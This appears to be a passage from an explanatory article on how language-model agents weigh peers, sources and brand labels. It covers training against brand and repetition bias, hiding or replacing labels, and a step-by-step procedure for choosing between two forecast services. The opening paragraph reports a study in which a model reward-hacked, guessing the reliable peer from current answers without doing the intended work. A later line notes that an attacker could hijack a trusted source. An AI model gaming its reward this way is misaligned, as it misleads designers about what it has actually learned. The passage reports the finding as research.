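Rewarding the model for naming the reliable peer helped only when the steps were separate. With a single prompt, it lowered accuracy in every row. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the intended work. The model could ignore the history and guess who was reliable from the current answers, which it can't do when those answers are withheld.

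The model could score 100% by copying the reliable peer, without solving every problem itself. The method is meant to produce this copying, but the results depend on such a peer being present.

The evidence for larger models is less clear. Zhou and colleagues tested several with four peers, one right by design and three instructed to introduce subtle errors. On graduate-level science questions where peers showed only their answers, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 90% to 100% and GPT-5.2's from 92.5% to 97.5%. However, the models in the comparison group saw no history, so the gain may come from having a history, the two steps, or both. The test had only 40 questions, so Gemini's improvement amounts to four answers.

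With ordinary peers of mixed ability, the same method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 90% to 85% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 92.5% to 85%. The strongest peer in that test was itself Gemini 3 Flash, so neither model had much to gain from finding the best peer.

The method's other weakness is that a model that trusts a source for its good record will still follow that source when it fails. Gemini 3 Flash fell more than 40 points when the researchers reversed the peers. An attacker could also take over a trusted source. The extra step requires another call to the model, but an agent can reuse the assessment until new results arrive.

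### Changing the training

Training can weaken a preference that prompts don't change, if the designer has access to the model's weights. Song and colleagues gave three small models pairs of products that met a request equally well. The models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of these pairs. The researchers then trained the models on 5,000 pairs in which the better product carried Amazon's name exactly half the time. After training, the models chose Amazon in 50% to 52% of the equally good pairs.

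This shows that balanced data can remove a preference for a name. The test included only equally good products, so it doesn't show that the models got better at finding the better one. The designer also has to balance the data for each shop and decide whether the data should be balanced at all, since a shop's name can be useful evidence when a listing says little.

Schuster and colleagues used training against a different fault, the tendency to believe a claim because it appears twice. They wanted Gemma-3-4B to ignore repetition without losing its preferences among sources. A frozen copy of the model acted as a teacher and saw each of two contradictory tables once. A second copy, the student, saw either the same prompt or a version in which one table appeared twice. Training minimised

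0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The larger term makes the student answer as if it had seen the repeated table only once. The smaller term keeps its ordinary answers close to the original model's.

The researchers trained the model with newspapers and private people as the sources, then tested it with government agencies and social media users. They also added a prompt to consider the credibility of the sources. Before training, repeating an unattributed table shifted the model's preference away from a government source by 45.9 points, compared with 9.6 points after training. The preference for the government source without repetition also shrank, from 29.6 points to 21.5. By subtraction, the government source went from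 trailing a repeated table by about 16 points to leading it by about 12. Against a repeated social media claim, it went from trailing by about 30 points to leading by about 2.

These results come from one small model and exact copies of invented tables. For exact copies, deleting duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler. But real websites paraphrase one another, and a filter that ignores sources would also delete independent confirmation. With this kind of training, the student also learns the teacher's preferences among sources, whether or not they are sound.

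### Hiding, replacing or keeping a label

The surest way to stop a name from biasing a choice is to hide it, but this also removes whatever the name says about reliability. Suppose the Nairobi agent can see only two conflicting forecasts and the names of the services. The better service is right in 73% of disagreements. If the agent sides with it in a share *s* of them, the agent is right in

0.73*s* + 0.27(1 − *s*)

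of these cases. With the names hidden it can only guess, and is right half the time. Keeping the names is therefore better whenever *s* is above 50%, even if the agent uses them crudely.

The answer changes when the agent can inspect what it is choosing. In Song and colleagues' search experiment, agents choosing between two results picked the worse one 68% of the time when site preferences favored it and 2% of the time when they favored the better one. If both situations are equally common, the average error rate is 35%, compared with 19% for neutral sites. Other differences between the sites may explain some of this gap, but when a hotel's listing already shows whether it has a pool, the booking site's name adds no information about that.

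**Hiding a label** makes sense if it carries no information about accuracy, as with race or gender, or if the model can directly check what matters. Deleting the label is safer than telling the model to ignore it, because that instruction made models in the urn game decline to assess people more often. Hiding a source's identity requires deleting its web address as well as its name.

An agent's own name can be worth hiding. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which language models exchange answers before settling on one. They removed the markers showing each agent which answer was its own, so it could no longer defer to a peer or stick to its own view because of who had written it. Across several models, deferring to peers was far more common than sticking to one's own view. But hiding identities makes an agent weigh all answers equally, which is right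 only if the participants are about equally reliable.

If a label stands for something the designer can measure, the model should get the measurement instead. A past success rate is better than a famous name, because it also works for a source the model has never heard of. Models have to interpret the measurement consistently, though. Khan and colleagues found that models always favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. That makes the h5-index a safer replacement than follower counts or founding dates.

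A label is worth keeping if it shows what the source knows about and nothing better is available. The *New England Journal of Medicine* deserves more weight on health than on computer vision, and its name lets a model make that distinction. A professional title is also worth keeping if it has been confirmed in a register. Users seem to want models to consider this kind of information. In a survey by Ashkinaze and colleagues, 96% of 144 American chatbot users agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

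A label can be hidden while the agent chooses and restored afterwards. For example, the agent can choose between "Tool 1" and "Tool 2" and still tell the user which company supplied the forecast.

### Two tools with ten past results each

Suppose a designer has ten past forecasts from each of the Nairobi services, and PlainCast got 8 right while Skyline got 6. The following procedure combines the remedies above, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

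1. **Remove tools that can't do the job.** A program compares each tool's region and limits with the request, in the same units.
2. **Count the results in code.** The outcomes should come from weather records, not from the services' own reports. Counting in code also avoids the errors that models make when they read a long log.
3. **Allow for luck.** Suppose again that half of all services are right 80% of the time and half 60%. Eight correct forecasts out of ten make the odds (4/3)⁸ × (1/2)² ≈ 2.5 to 1 that PlainCast is one of the good ones, so its estimated accuracy is 74%. The same calculation gives 65% for Skyline.
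4. **Show the model only what it needs.** Each tool gets a neutral name, its verified fields, its estimated accuracy and the number of results behind it. The program leaves out sales text and web addresses, and randomises the order.
5. **State the rule.** The model should choose the tool with the higher estimate unless the request gives it a reason that the record doesn't cover. If there is no such reason to look for, the program can make the choice without a model.
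6. **Decide when to check.** If the agent consults both services and they disagree, PlainCast has about a 61% chance of being right, assuming independent errors and even prior odds. A check that always settled the question would therefore be worth up to 39% of the cost of a mistake.
7. **Test the finished system.** Swapping the two records should reverse the choice. Swapping the original names and descriptions, or the order, should not.
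8. **Keep the records current.** The agent should occasionally consult Skyline even while PlainCast leads, or Skyline's record will never improve. Recent results should count for more, so that a service that gets worse loses its lead.

The last step matters because ten results are a small sample. If PlainCast's true accuracy were 80% and Skyline's were 60%, then after ten forecasts each, Skyline would have the better record about 11% of the time and the two would tie about 12% of the time.
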